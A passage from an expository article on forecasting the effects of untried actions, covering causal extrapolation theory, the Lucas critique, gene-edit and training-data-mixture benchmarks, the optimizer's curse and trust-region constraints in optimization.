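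*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) uses data in which only one lever is active at a time. It assumes that the levers interact through a curve g applied to a weighted sum of the levers plus noise. In the simplest case, the outcome is g(lever 1 + lever 2 + noise). A record with lever 1 at 3, lever 2 at 0 and noise of 2 has the outcome g(5). Setting the levers to 3 and 2 with no noise would give the same outcome, so the single-lever records contain information about the combination.

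The guarantee covers new combinations of amounts that somebody has tried separately, but not amounts larger than those tried. It also requires the interaction part of the outcome to always rise or always fall with the noise. Šola and colleagues acknowledge that their neural-network version does not enforce all the theory's assumptions. They usually include one interaction term and find that adding more rarely helps much, but they say this is hard to check with single-lever data alone.

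Another approach assumes that effects add up in a hidden space, even if they don't in the measurements. In *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025) model gene knockouts (edits that switch off a gene) and similar interventions as fixed shifts in a cell's hidden state, which an unknown nonlinear function turns into measurements. If the hidden state has a normal distribution, the function is smooth and invertible, and the training interventions are varied enough, the data determine the results of every intervention that is a linear combination of those in training. These include double knockouts and, if the hidden shift is proportional to the dose, larger doses.

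Suppose knocking out gene 1 shifts a cell's two hidden variables by (1, 0), gene 2 by (0, 1) and gene 3 by (1, 1). After training on untreated cells and on the knockouts of genes 1 and 2, the model can forecast the double knockout, which shifts the cell by (1, 1). Knocking out gene 3 alone has the same effect, but the model can't forecast it, because no training data connect the label "gene 3" to any shift.

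In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for what such results have in common. In their framework, a condition such as an intervention changes the distribution of hidden variables, called concepts, which generate the measurements. To compare a condition with a baseline, they divide the probability of a hidden state under the condition by its probability under the baseline and take the logarithm.

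If two models agree on all the conditions in the data, some transformation converts the hidden states of one into those of the other and matches these log ratios. The models also agree on a new condition exactly when the same transformation matches the ratios there. Yi and colleagues prove that it does if the log ratios are a linear function of a fixed description of each condition, plus a constant, and the new description is a weighted average of the old ones, with negative weights allowed. Agreement is not guaranteed for a model that can assign any effect to each condition, because it can change its forecast for the new condition without changing the others.

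Suppose there are ten switches, and the log ratios contain effects of single switches and pairs but no interactions among three or more. Data from the baseline, the 10 single switches and the 45 pairs then determine the results of all 1,024 combinations. But data from those 56 conditions can't show whether three or more switches interact. The theory also requires the same hidden states to be possible in every condition, so it doesn't cover an intervention that fixes a hidden variable at an exact value.

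None of these results applies to a variable that nobody has ever changed, unless someone describes it in a way that links it to variables with data. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest describing genes by their known similarities, much as the café's owner described delivery as a shorter walk.

### When people respond to the policy

All of these methods assume that an intervention leaves the rest of the mechanism unchanged. In Christiansen and colleagues' framework, for example, setting X changes neither the causal function nor the other influences on the outcome. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that this assumption often fails for economic policy, because people base their decisions on what they expect the government to do. Their behaviour changes when the policy does, so relations estimated under the old policy may no longer hold, a problem economists call the Lucas critique.

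A simple example uses inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment, in percent, follows this equation:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

In the past, inflation varied at random between 0% and 4%, and people always expected 2%. A regression on those records would give:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

The government now considers keeping inflation at 4%. The regression forecasts 4% unemployment, which is correct as long as people still expect 2% inflation. Once they expect 4%, they set wages and prices accordingly, and unemployment returns to 5%.

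The policy of keeping inflation at 4% is new, but the rate itself is within the training range. Past inflation was also random, so neither extrapolation in the inflation rate nor confounding explains the error. A random forest trained on the same two columns would make a similar mistake.

The usual reply is that a model can still forecast accurately after a change of policy if it describes behaviour that stays the same. In the example, the equation with expected inflation holds under both policies. An economist who knew this equation and how people form expectations would forecast that unemployment would fall temporarily and then return to 5%. Lucas favoured this approach, and many economists have since built models from people's preferences and the technology available to firms. They assume that neither depends on policy.

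This reply assumes that the economist has chosen the right equation. Because people always expected 2% inflation, both equations fit the old records equally well, so the economist needs another reason to prefer the one with expectations. Records from a period with a different policy could help distinguish them. The supposedly stable behaviour might also change if, for instance, people revise their expectations faster after a government has surprised them several times.

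The critique matters most when the people affected know about the policy and can gain by responding to it. A clinic's prescribing rules do not change a drug's effect on a cell, but they might change what patients tell their doctors. If the clinic announced that it would reserve high doses for patients with severe symptoms, some patients would probably exaggerate their symptoms. A model trained on the old severity scores would overestimate how ill those patients were.

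## Tests on held-out interventions: gene edits and training-data mixtures

Researchers can check a forecast of an untried intervention by carrying out the intervention, and they have done this on a large scale in two fields. Cell biologists forecast how turning a gene up or down will change the activity of a cell's other genes, and language-model developers forecast how a new mixture of training text will change a model's performance. In both fields, researchers choose the interventions themselves, largely at random, so confounding matters much less than in clinical records.

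### Two genes at once

Researchers can use CRISPR to turn a chosen gene's activity up or down, then measure the activity, or expression, of thousands of other genes. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, too many for any laboratory to test.

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested whether deep learning models can forecast the effects of gene edits they were not trained on. They used data from human leukaemia cells in which an earlier team had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. They trained each model on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then used it to forecast the effects of the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits of the pairs.

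They tested seven deep models. Five were foundation models, which learn from large collections of cells before anyone adapts them to a task: scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE. The other two were GEARS and CPA. The researchers compared them with a no-change forecast, which gives every pair the expression of untreated cells, and with an additive rule:

forecast for A and B together = y(A) + y(B) − y(0)

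Here y(A) is the average expression after switching up gene A alone, and y(0) is the expression of untreated cells. Expression is on a logarithmic scale, so adding two effects multiplies the fold changes. If A alone doubles the expression of a third gene and B alone triples it, the rule forecasts six times the untreated level. The rule has nothing to fit and uses no data on pairs. It is the same sum that the boosted one-split trees approached in the example of the shop with two levers.

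All seven deep models had substantially larger errors than the additive rule. The main measure was the distance between forecast and observed expression across the 1,000 most active genes, but other measures and other sets of genes gave the same overall result.

The rule does well because the genes in these data seldom interact. Of the 124,000 values (1,000 measured genes for each of 124 pairs), only 5,035, about 4%, differed from the sum by more than noise would explain. A flexible model might still be useful for finding those exceptions, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues checked whether the models' largest departures from the sum were real interactions. None of the models identified interactions better than the no-change forecast, which can only find cases where the joint effect falls short of the sum. The deep models also forecast mostly shortfalls, and their rare forecasts of a joint effect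 larger than the sum were usually wrong.

### A gene that nobody has switched

Forecasting the effect of an untried gene is harder, because the lever itself is new. For this test, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used three datasets in which researchers had switched genes down one at a time. One baseline was the average outcome of all the training edits. The other was a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

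Y holds the outcomes, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each edit, and b is the average outcome. G describes each measured gene with ten numbers, and P does the same for each edited gene. Fitting the model means finding W, which links the two descriptions.

The model can represent an unedited gene because the experiments measured that gene's expression when other genes were edited. It takes the gene's ten numbers from G and uses them in P. This assumes genes that respond alike also have similar effects when edited.

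None of the deep models consistently beat the average or the linear model. The best method was the same linear model with P taken from a separate dataset of edits, which in two of the three tests came from a different type of cell. Learning from other edits helped, while learning from millions of unedited cells gave only a small benefit. This fits the distinction between observing and intervening, although the test didn't isolate that cause.

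The researchers asked the deep models' developers to review the code to avoid misusing the models. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so the paper reports results from the original version. The benchmark has only four datasets, and some of the edits in them may not have worked, but other groups have reported similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, report a simple baseline that beats leading deep models. Viñas Torné and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, found that simple averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets.

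### The dispute over metrics

An average can score well because many edits have a similar effect. *TxPert* (Wenkel, Tu and colleagues) attributes this to a general stress response, in which a damaged cell stops growing and starts recycling its parts. The response is strongest when the edit hits a gene the cell needs to survive. But the average gives the same forecast for every edit, so it can't help someone choose between them.

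Wu, Nassar and colleagues (2024) show in *PerturBench* how much the choice of metric matters. They use results from two types of cell to forecast the effects of drugs in a third type, where nobody had tried those drugs. Their rank score measures how often another drug's forecast is closer to the observed outcome than the right drug's is. A perfect score is 0, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Error | Rank score |
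|---|---|---|
| Network that ignores which drug it is | 0.023 | 0.50 |
| Linear model | 0.030 | 0.27 |
| Network that adds drug and cell effects in a hidden space | 0.018 | 0.15 |

By error alone, a network that can't tell the drugs apart looks better than the linear model.

Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, argue that poorly calibrated metrics explain most of the bad results for deep learning. They call a metric well calibrated if it clearly separates a forecast known to be good from an uninformative one. Across 14 datasets, the usual squared error and the correlation between forecast and observed changes often failed this test. On metrics that passed, deep models beat the average, no-change and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive rule.

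One well-calibrated metric gives more weight to the genes that respond to the edit. *Diversity by Design* (2025) recommends it for training as well, because ordinary squared error dilutes the real signal and pushes models towards the same forecast for every edit. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, reply that every metric has a weakness. For example, scoring only the genes that changed most doesn't penalize a model for forecasting changes in genes that didn't change. It also requires knowing which genes changed most, which nobody knows until after the experiment.

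Both sides have a point, and the right metric depends on the decision. Someone ranking candidate edits needs a model that can tell them apart, while someone who must know the size of an effect needs a model with a small error. Metrics and datasets can also make weak methods look good. In the Virtual Cell Challenge, a public competition, some leading teams gave their entries names that referred to hacking the leaderboard. LaPierre, in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, reports that a simple regression on averaged cells ranked 38th of more than 1,200 entries and first in correlation. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen (2026) used a majority vote to forecast whether a gene would respond, or in which direction. The vote was right 62% to 80% of the time on curated benchmarks, but its accuracy fell sharply on the full, unfiltered data.

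### Models that beat the simple rules

Some deep models now do better than these baselines. TxPert, Wenkel and colleagues' model, represents each gene by its place in networks of known gene relationships. It beat the average on unseen single genes in all four cell types tested, and it beat the additive rule on unseen pairs. In two of the four cell types, its forecasts matched the observed changes about as well as two halves of the same experiment matched each other. It was much further from that standard at telling edits apart.

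These results use the correlation that Miller and colleagues criticise, but that measure favours the average, so beating the average on it is still impressive. To test whether the networks were responsible, Wenkel and colleagues rewired a growing share of the connections at random and retrained the model each time. Its accuracy fell steadily.

The additive rule remains hard to beat by much on pairs of gene edits. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) presents a neural network that outperformed a random forest, a penalised linear regression and a nearest-neighbour method, but the additive rule was competitive with the network.

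Simple methods also do well at forecasting the effects of familiar edits in a new type of cell. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) trained models on three cell types and tested their forecasts on a fourth. Averaging each edit's effects in the first three types gave forecasts that correlated more strongly with the true effects than those of any trained model, including the paper's own.

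Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, improve on such averages with a linear method called BiPert. They summarise each edit in 50 numbers that are the same for all cell types. They use edits already measured in the new cell type to estimate how those numbers translate into changes in its genes. On four cell types, BiPert's predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the measured effects, compared with 0.38 for an earlier linear method. BiPert also beat State, a deep model built for this task. A pretrained tabular model with outside information about the genes scored 0.48, although BiPert did slightly better on a harder pair of cell types.

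How flexible the method should be depends on the amount of data. The table compares BiPert, using 30 numbers for each edit, to a restricted version that starts from the average of the other cell types and learns only a small correction.

| Edits measured in the new type of cell | Average of the other types | Restricted version | BiPert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.320 | 0.355 | 0.332 |
| 100 | 0.320 | 0.366 | 0.395 |

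### Choosing a blend of training text

A language model's training text comes from several domains, such as web pages, computer code and scientific papers, and the share of each one matters. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *REGMIX*, trained 64 models on different blends. On one benchmark, the worst scored 18.9 and the best 33.5. Trying many blends at full size costs too much, so they used a regression:

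1. Train many small language models, each on a different random blend.
2. Fit a regression that forecasts a model's loss (its error in predicting text) from the shares in its blend.
3. Use the regression to forecast the loss of a very large number of new blends. A million forecasts take less than ten seconds.
4. Average the 100 blends with the best forecasts, and train the large model on the result.

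This assumes that the ranking of blends is the same for small and large models. Liu and colleagues trained 512 small models on blends of 17 domains. They then fitted a linear regression and LightGBM, a form of gradient boosting, to predict the loss on Pile-CC, a collection of web pages. The table shows the correlation between the forecast and actual rankings of unseen blends, where 100 is perfect.

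| Test | Linear | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Small models | 90.08 | 98.45 |
| Models with a thousand times as many parameters | 88.01 | 97.12 |
| Small models, with Pile-CC removed from every blend | 83.00 | 95.47 |

The last test, which Liu and colleagues describe as out-of-distribution, was out-of-distribution only for the language models, which had to predict a kind of text missing from their training. The regression learned from blends of the 16 remaining domains and forecast other blends of the same domains.

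The chosen blend was 87% Pile-CC, compared with 14% in the blend the dataset's creators picked by hand. It raised the average benchmark score from 45.1 to 47.3. But training on Pile-CC alone, which needs no regression, gave a score of 46.8, so a simple guess would have achieved most of the gain.

### Why the log-linear model won

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, compared more kinds of regression while developing Olmo 3, a family of open language models. They divided web text into 24 topics and measured performance on 52 tasks. For each task, their log-linear model forecasts the loss as:

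loss = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + a₂₄p₂₄)

Here p₁ to p₂₄ are the shares, c is a floor on the loss, and each a is negative if more of its topic helps. The first few percent of a helpful topic reduce the loss more than the next few.

To see why the curve matters, suppose there are only two domains, web text and code. The loss on a reading task is 2 + exp(−3 × web share), and the loss on a programming task is 2 + exp(−3 × code share).

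| Web share | Reading loss | Programming loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 2.05 | 2.52 |
| 50% | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| 100% | 2.05 | 3.00 | 2.52 |

An even split is best because the first half of each ingredient provides most of its benefit. A linear model can't represent this because it forecasts the same effect for each extra percent of a domain. Unless there is a tie, its best forecast is therefore for training on one domain alone. A single log-linear curve has the same problem, but the average of several curves can give the best forecast for a blend. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues got better results from a separate curve for each task than from one curve for the average.

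The log-linear model fitted best from 75 small training runs onwards, but with 25 runs another simple formula fitted best. Boosted trees needed more than 118 runs to fit adequately. The researchers also trained billion-parameter models on the blends selected with each regression after 128 runs, and the log-linear model's blend performed best.

This does not contradict the results of Liu and colleagues, who had about 30 runs per domain, compared with about five here. Boosted trees need enough examples to learn the curve that is built into the log-linear formula, and Liu and colleagues' own results show that additional runs especially helped the trees. They also compared the trees only with a linear model. The targets differed too, with one study forecasting the loss on a single collection of text and the other an average over many tasks.

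### Were the chosen blends really new?

The chosen blends were new combinations but probably not far from the sampled ones. Liu and colleagues drew blends so that a domain's share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Their most extreme setting takes nearly all the text from one domain, so some of the 512 blends very likely had more than 87% Pile-CC. Averaging the best 100 candidates also makes an extreme choice less likely. Tree ensembles make flat forecasts beyond their training range, but for these reasons that would have done little harm here.

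Chen and colleagues used a solver that could choose any blend. It worked best with a penalty for moving away from the natural blend, in which each topic's share is proportional to the amount of text available. Without the penalty, the solver found a blend that was forecast to do better but actually did worse.

A large training run may have to repeat text from a small domain many times, so Chen and colleagues limited how much of each domain the final blend could use. The final blend was better when the small runs could exceed this limit than when they all had to stay within it, probably because the small runs then covered more of the possible blends.

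Predicting results for larger models and datasets is a clearer case of extrapolation. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) derives a formula from the assumption that a model can learn only a limited number of skills, so the training domains compete for its capacity. In a simplified version, the loss on a domain is 1 divided by the share of capacity devoted to it. If web text rises from 50% to 80% of a two-domain blend, the best division of capacity gives it two thirds instead of half. The loss on web text then falls by a quarter, and the loss on the other domain rises by half. The full formula fitted the data better than earlier formulas did, and it used far fewer free parameters. When fitted only on small models, it also picked highly effective blends for models and datasets larger than any used in the fitting.

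Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSALMIX*, instead deal with changes in circumstances, because the best blend may depend on the quality of the available text. They use a causal forest, which estimates how an action's effect varies with circumstances, and they claim to identify effects only near blends that past runs have covered. In one test, their blend averaged 33.4 across benchmarks, compared with 26.8 for Liu and colleagues' method. Giving every domain an equal share scored 30.5, so a simple rule again beat Liu and colleagues' fitted regression.

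### The right shape matters more than simplicity

In both fields, the methods that did best with limited data assumed a relationship between intervention and outcome that was close to the real one. Adding effects works for gene pairs because few genes interact, and the log-linear curve works for blends because extra text of one kind has diminishing returns. Neither simplicity nor complexity was enough alone, since a straight line ranked blends much less accurately than boosted trees did, and seven deep models did worse than a rule with no fitted parameters. Complex models succeeded when they had more information to use, such as TxPert's gene networks or the results of hundreds of training runs.

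The gene tests are better evidence about novel actions because they involved untried genes and untried pairs of genes, whereas the tests on training-data mixtures mostly measured interpolation. But the 100 single-gene experiments could not have shown that the additive rule would work for pairs. Researchers learned that by increasing the activity of both genes in 124 pairs and measuring the effects.

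## What goes wrong when the forecast chooses the action

A solver compares a very large number of actions and returns the one with the best forecast. That forecast may be good because the action is good, or because the model overestimates it, as with the disappointing blend of training text that Chen and colleagues' solver chose.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem and measured it in a simple case. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and someone estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a person who always picks the option with the highest estimate will get 0.85 less than estimated, on average.

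The disappointment grows with the number of options. It averages 1.54 standard deviations of the forecast error with ten equally good options and about 2 with thirty. If a shop compares ten prices that would all bring in $1,000 a week, and its forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $100, the highest forecast will average $1,154.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that unbiased estimates never prevent this. The chosen option is the one with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. The chosen option's estimate is therefore at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. So the chosen option's estimate minus its true value is at least as large as the same difference for the best option. Because the estimates are unbiased, that difference averages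 zero for the best option, so it averages zero or more for the chosen option.

Estimation errors do less harm when the options' true values differ. If the three are worth −1, 0 and 1, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. (This figure is from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction; the original paper gave 0.22.) Errors shared across options also do less harm. If a shop overestimates demand by 10% at every price, its revenue forecasts are too high, but it still picks the right price. Neighbouring actions usually share most of their error, so a solver that compares a million doses doesn't have a million independent chances to be wrong.

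The curse is worse when some forecasts are less accurate than others, as forecasts for untried actions usually are. Suppose a shop compares two promotions that would each bring 100 extra sales. It has run one many times, and its forecast for that one is either 5 too high or 5 too low. The other is new, and its forecast is either 30 too high or 30 too low. If the forecast for the new promotion is 130, the shop runs it and gets 30 fewer sales than forecast. If the forecast is 70, the shop runs the familiar one. The shop therefore runs the new promotion only when it has overestimated the sales. If the new promotion would bring only 80 extra sales, its forecast would be 110 or 50, and the shop would still choose it half the time, losing 20 sales each time.

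Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, giving less weight to the noisier estimates. Suppose promotions bring 100 extra sales on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If e is the standard deviation of a forecast's error, and the errors are roughly normal, the corrected forecast is:

100 + (forecast − 100) × 10² / (10² + e²)

A forecast of 105 for the familiar promotion, with an e of 5, becomes 104. A forecast of 130 for the new one, with an e of 30, becomes 103, so the familiar promotion is now slightly ahead. If the prior and the values of e are right, choosing by the corrected forecasts removes the curse.

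Ben-Haim asks where these probabilities are supposed to come from. A hierarchical model can estimate the prior from the spread of the forecasts. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, attributes this approach to Smith and Winkler. For an untried action, e is harder to estimate than the prior. The usual standard error is likely to be too small, and the corrected forecast will then still be too high.

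### Choosing a dose

Suppose the clinic's drug costs 0.5 per unit, and the clinic will consider any dose up to 100. It wants the highest net benefit, which is the outcome minus the cost.

| Method | Dose chosen | Forecast net benefit | Actual, if the trend continues | Actual, if the effect levels off at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 100 | 150 | 150 | −30 |
| Hand-built tree | Just above 8.5 | 14.75 | 12.75 | 12.75 |
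| Straight line, doses 1 to 10 only | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

With the straight line, each extra unit of dose adds 2 to the forecast outcome and 0.5 to the cost, so the search always chooses the highest dose the clinic allows, even if that is 1,000. The records affect this choice only by putting the slope above 0.5.

The tree forecasts an outcome of 19 for every dose above 8.5, so raising the dose further adds cost without improving the forecast outcome. The resulting dose is safe, and if the effect levels off, the clinic loses only 2.25 compared with the best possible dose. If the trend continues, the clinic misses out on about 137 of the 150 it could have had.

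Dose 100 might be a reasonable gamble if the table's two cases were the only possibilities, because it would have the higher average net benefit whenever the trend had more than about a 24% chance of continuing. But the drug could also become harmful above dose 10. If the outcome fell by 2 for each additional unit, dose 100 would give a net benefit of −210.

The tree leads to a cautious dose here only because the drug has a cost. If the drug were free, every dose above 8.5 would score the same, and a solver might return 9 or 100. The bakery's flat sales forecast led to an extreme price in a similar way.

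### A test with 210 searches

*Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues, 2022) is an early controlled comparison of searches with and without trust regions, which are limits that keep a search close to the training data. The researchers used seven mathematical functions with two to ten inputs and known lowest values. For each function, they generated ten datasets of 1,000 points with noisy outcomes. They trained a linear model, a random forest and a neural network on each dataset, for a total of 210 cases. In each case, a solver looked for the inputs with the lowest forecast, and the researchers calculated the function's true value at those inputs.

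The table shows average true values, where lower is better. The lowest possible value is −6.55 for Peaks and 0 for the others. An isolation forest, a method for detecting outliers, sets the limit. The last column shows the true value at the training point with the lowest recorded outcome, which is the result of repeating the best past action.

| Function | Linear, no limit | Linear, with limit | Forest, no limit | Forest, with limit | Best past action |
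|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beale | 3,408 | 8 | 101 | 2 | 2 |
| Peaks | 0.00 | −2.01 | −6.03 | −6.16 | −4.95 |
| Griewank | 1.04 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Powell | 30,014 | 197 | 689 | 30 | 110 |
| Quintic | 3,941 | 47 | 196 | 63 | 236 |
| Qing | 1,781 | 94 | 236 | 51 | 54 |
| Rastrigin | 260 | 107 | 84 | 58 | 63 |

Without a limit, the forest gave worse results than the best past action on five of the seven functions, but with the limit it did at least as well on all seven. Neural networks without a limit could be almost as bad as linear models, averaging 2,384 on Beale. The isolation-forest limit improved the result in 194 of the 210 cases and worsened it in 15. On average, it closed 73% of the gap between the unlimited result and the lowest possible value.

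These results are weak evidence against linear models in general, because the ones tested had learned almost nothing. Their R² on held-out points was between −0.02 and 0.06, compared with 0.15 to 0.45 for the forests. A straight line can't represent a bowl-shaped function, and its lowest forecast is always at the edge of the region searched. On Beale, the linear forecast at the chosen point differed from the true value by 4,980 on average, more than the true value. The models had probably forecast numbers far below zero, although the function is never negative.

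The test also favours trust regions. They keep the search close to the training data, and Shi and colleagues centred that data on the correct answer, each function's lowest point.

In all of these searches, the researchers limited each input to the range its data covered, but the solver could still choose combinations of inputs that the data did not cover. Shi and colleagues show this with real data on wine, where more acidic wines have a lower pH. They trained a neural network to forecast critics' scores and searched for the wine with the highest forecast. The search returned a wine with high acidity and a high pH, which a winemaker might not be able to produce.

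### Keeping the search close to the data

The convex hull is the most common trust region. The solver may choose only weighted averages of recorded actions, with no negative weights. For the clinic, this means doses 1 to 10, as in the last row of the dose table. Within that range the straight line fits perfectly, so it leads to a slightly better dose than the tree.

*Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues, 2021) tested this limit on food aid. Each of about 120,000 simulated food baskets contained up to 25 foods and had a palatability score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained models to forecast the score, then searched for the cheapest basket that met nutritional needs and had a forecast score of at least 0.5. They repeated the search with 100 sets of prices. The table gives the typical error of each model's forecasts (the square root of the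 reported squared error).

| Model | Held-out baskets | Chosen baskets, no limit | Chosen baskets, within the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Random forest | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Boosted trees | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Neural network | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

The boosted trees were far more accurate than the linear model on held-out baskets, but both had a typical error of about half the scale on the baskets that the unlimited search chose. Held-out accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how these two models would perform on the chosen baskets. When the search was limited, the errors returned to roughly their usual size.

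A search limited to the hull may still end up in an area inside it with few records. In Shi and colleagues' test, the hull limit closed only 44% of the gap to the optimum. On the Beale function, the limit left the forest's average result unchanged at 101, presumably because the bad choices were already inside the hull, in such areas. Maragno and colleagues suggest dividing the records into clusters and allowing only actions inside the hull of one of the clusters.

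An isolation forest detects sparse areas directly, using trees that split the data on a random input at a random threshold. A point in a sparse area is usually alone after a few splits, while a point in a dense area takes many more to separate. Shi and colleagues required the chosen action to fall into a leaf more than five or six splits deep in every tree. They set this cut-off, which varied by function, at about half the average depth of the training points.

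Like a random forest, an isolation forest gives the same score to dose 10 and dose 100 if all its thresholds lie within the range of the data, so a limit on that score that allows one dose also allows the other. A search that uses an isolation forest therefore also needs a separate limit on each input, as Shi and colleagues' searches had.

Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil (2026), in *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)*, use a smaller trust region that moves. Their method works in four steps:

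1. Take the records nearest to the current candidate action.
2. Fit a simple model to them, and add more records or more curved terms as long as this reduces the error on held-out records.
3. Find the best action within the convex hull of those records.
4. Move to that action and repeat.

They tested it on the Rosenbrock function, a curved valley whose lowest value is 0, using 100 noisy points. Without a trust region, a search using one polynomial fitted to all the points chose a point where the polynomial forecast −11,614 but the true value is about 20,700. Even a polynomial of the correct degree could not capture the valley from these data. When the local model had a low held-out error, the local method's candidates were mostly close to the valley floor. Some candidates from local models with a high error were very poor, so the user has to check that error before accepting an answer. The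 comparison doesn't separate the benefit of local models from that of the trust region.

### When the best action is new

Staying within a trust region means missing any benefit outside it. If the drug's trend continues, the clinic misses 135 of the possible 150 by staying within doses 1 to 10.

The hull is even stricter for combinations of yes-or-no choices. Maragno and colleagues used records of chemotherapy trials up to 2008 to choose drug regimens for later groups of patients. In their model, each drug is either in the regimen (1) or not (0). The hull allows only weighted averages of past regimens, and an average can be 0 or 1 for every drug only if all the regimens in it used the same drugs. The search could therefore change the doses but never propose a new combination. This protects patients from untested combinations, but finding promising new ones is one of the main reasons to run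 a trial.

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues removed all the training points around each function's optimum. The isolation-forest limit still gave the best average result in 14 of the 21 pairings of function and model. On Peaks, however, the random forest reached only −1.92 with the limit and −2.39 without it, while the function's minimum is −6.55. Data still surrounded each gap, so this was a milder test than forecasting the effect of a dose ten times higher than any on record.

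Maragno and colleagues also tried enlarging the hull by a set distance. As the distance grew, the food baskets became cheaper. Their true palatability stayed near the required 0.5 for distances below 0.25, so the model could still forecast a little way outside the hull. The researchers could tell where its forecasts stopped working only because they had a simulator to calculate the true scores.

If new trials are possible, the limit can move outwards as results come in. This is the older meaning of a trust region in optimization, which *MTRBO* (2026) traces to work from 1944. *A Tutorial Review of Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes a version for searches over arrangements of atoms. If the search proposes an arrangement too unlike any in the training data, the algorithm pulls it back to the boundary and runs the full physical calculation there. The boundary expands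 as data accumulate, up to a fixed maximum.

The clinic could do the same by allowing doses up to 20% above the highest one tried, so the next dose would be 12. If the effect has levelled off, the net benefit there is 14, 1 less than at dose 10, and the clinic can stop. If the trend continues, the net benefit is 18 and the limit rises to 14.4. If it kept continuing, the clinic would reach dose 100 in 13 rounds. With noisy outcomes, each round would need enough patients to show whether the trend had continued.

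A search can also subtract a penalty from each action's forecast that grows with the action's distance from the training data, instead of setting a hard limit. To be chosen, an action must then have a forecast good enough to outweigh its penalty. *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* (Schweidtmann, Bongartz and Mitsos, 2022) points out that researchers have also used a distance term with the opposite sign, to encourage exploration when they can run new experiments.

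### Prices close to experience

A tree model can work within narrow limits, as a retailer's field test shows. *Analytics for an Online Retailer* (2016) describes a pricing tool that Ferreira, Lee and Simchi-Levi built for Rue La La, a website that sells designer clothing and accessories in sales lasting one to four days. Most of its revenue comes from products it has never sold before. Of the several regression methods they compared, the most accurate was an average of 100 regression trees, each trained on a random sample of past sales. The trees could forecast demand for new products from features such as price, discount and the prices of competing products, all of which had varied in the past.

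Ferreira and colleagues knew that trees extrapolate poorly, and they relied partly on price limits to avoid the problem. The tool could not set a price below what the company would normally have charged. It could raise that price by at most $15 or 15%, whichever was larger, and had to keep a minimum discount from the manufacturer's suggested price. A product that would normally cost $24.90 could therefore be priced at $39.90 at most, and the company had presumably sold many other products at that price.

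Between January and May 2014, the tool recommended higher prices for about 6,000 products. The company raised the prices of roughly half and left the rest unchanged for comparison. Ferreira and colleagues estimate that the increases raised revenue in the first group by 9.7%, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.3% to 17.8%.

The researchers balanced the two groups on price, discount and forecast sales, but the assignment wasn't random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also didn't test the tool without its price limits, or a linear model with the same limits, so the result doesn't show how much the trees or the limits contributed.

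The share of stock sold fell in the cheapest of five price groups, while the other four showed no statistically clear fall. A tree forecasts the same demand for two prices in the same leaf, so a search for the price that brings in the most revenue will pick the higher one, even if it would put some customers off. A $15 increase is also a much larger proportion of a cheap product's price, which may be why the fall appeared in the cheapest group.

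## How AI agents' world models do on unfamiliar actions

A robot must choose a sequence of actions, while a pricing tool needs only one forecast for each price. Each of the robot's forecasts builds on the one before, so a mistake about one unfamiliar action carries over into every later step.

### A robot that planned with random forests

In *TEXPLORE*, Hester and Stone (2012) built a robot-learning agent whose world model consisted of random forests. The agent learned by trying actions and collecting rewards, and it had to learn from few trials because trials on a real robot take time and can damage it. In the final demonstration, it learned to control the speed of an autonomous vehicle.

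From the current state and the action, one forest forecasts the reward, and a separate forest forecasts the change in each feature of the state, such as position or speed. The agent forecasts changes because they are often the same in many places, as when a step east adds one to the position everywhere in a room except at the wall. For continuous quantities, each tree has linear models in its leaves, so the forecasts continue a nearby slope instead of going flat.

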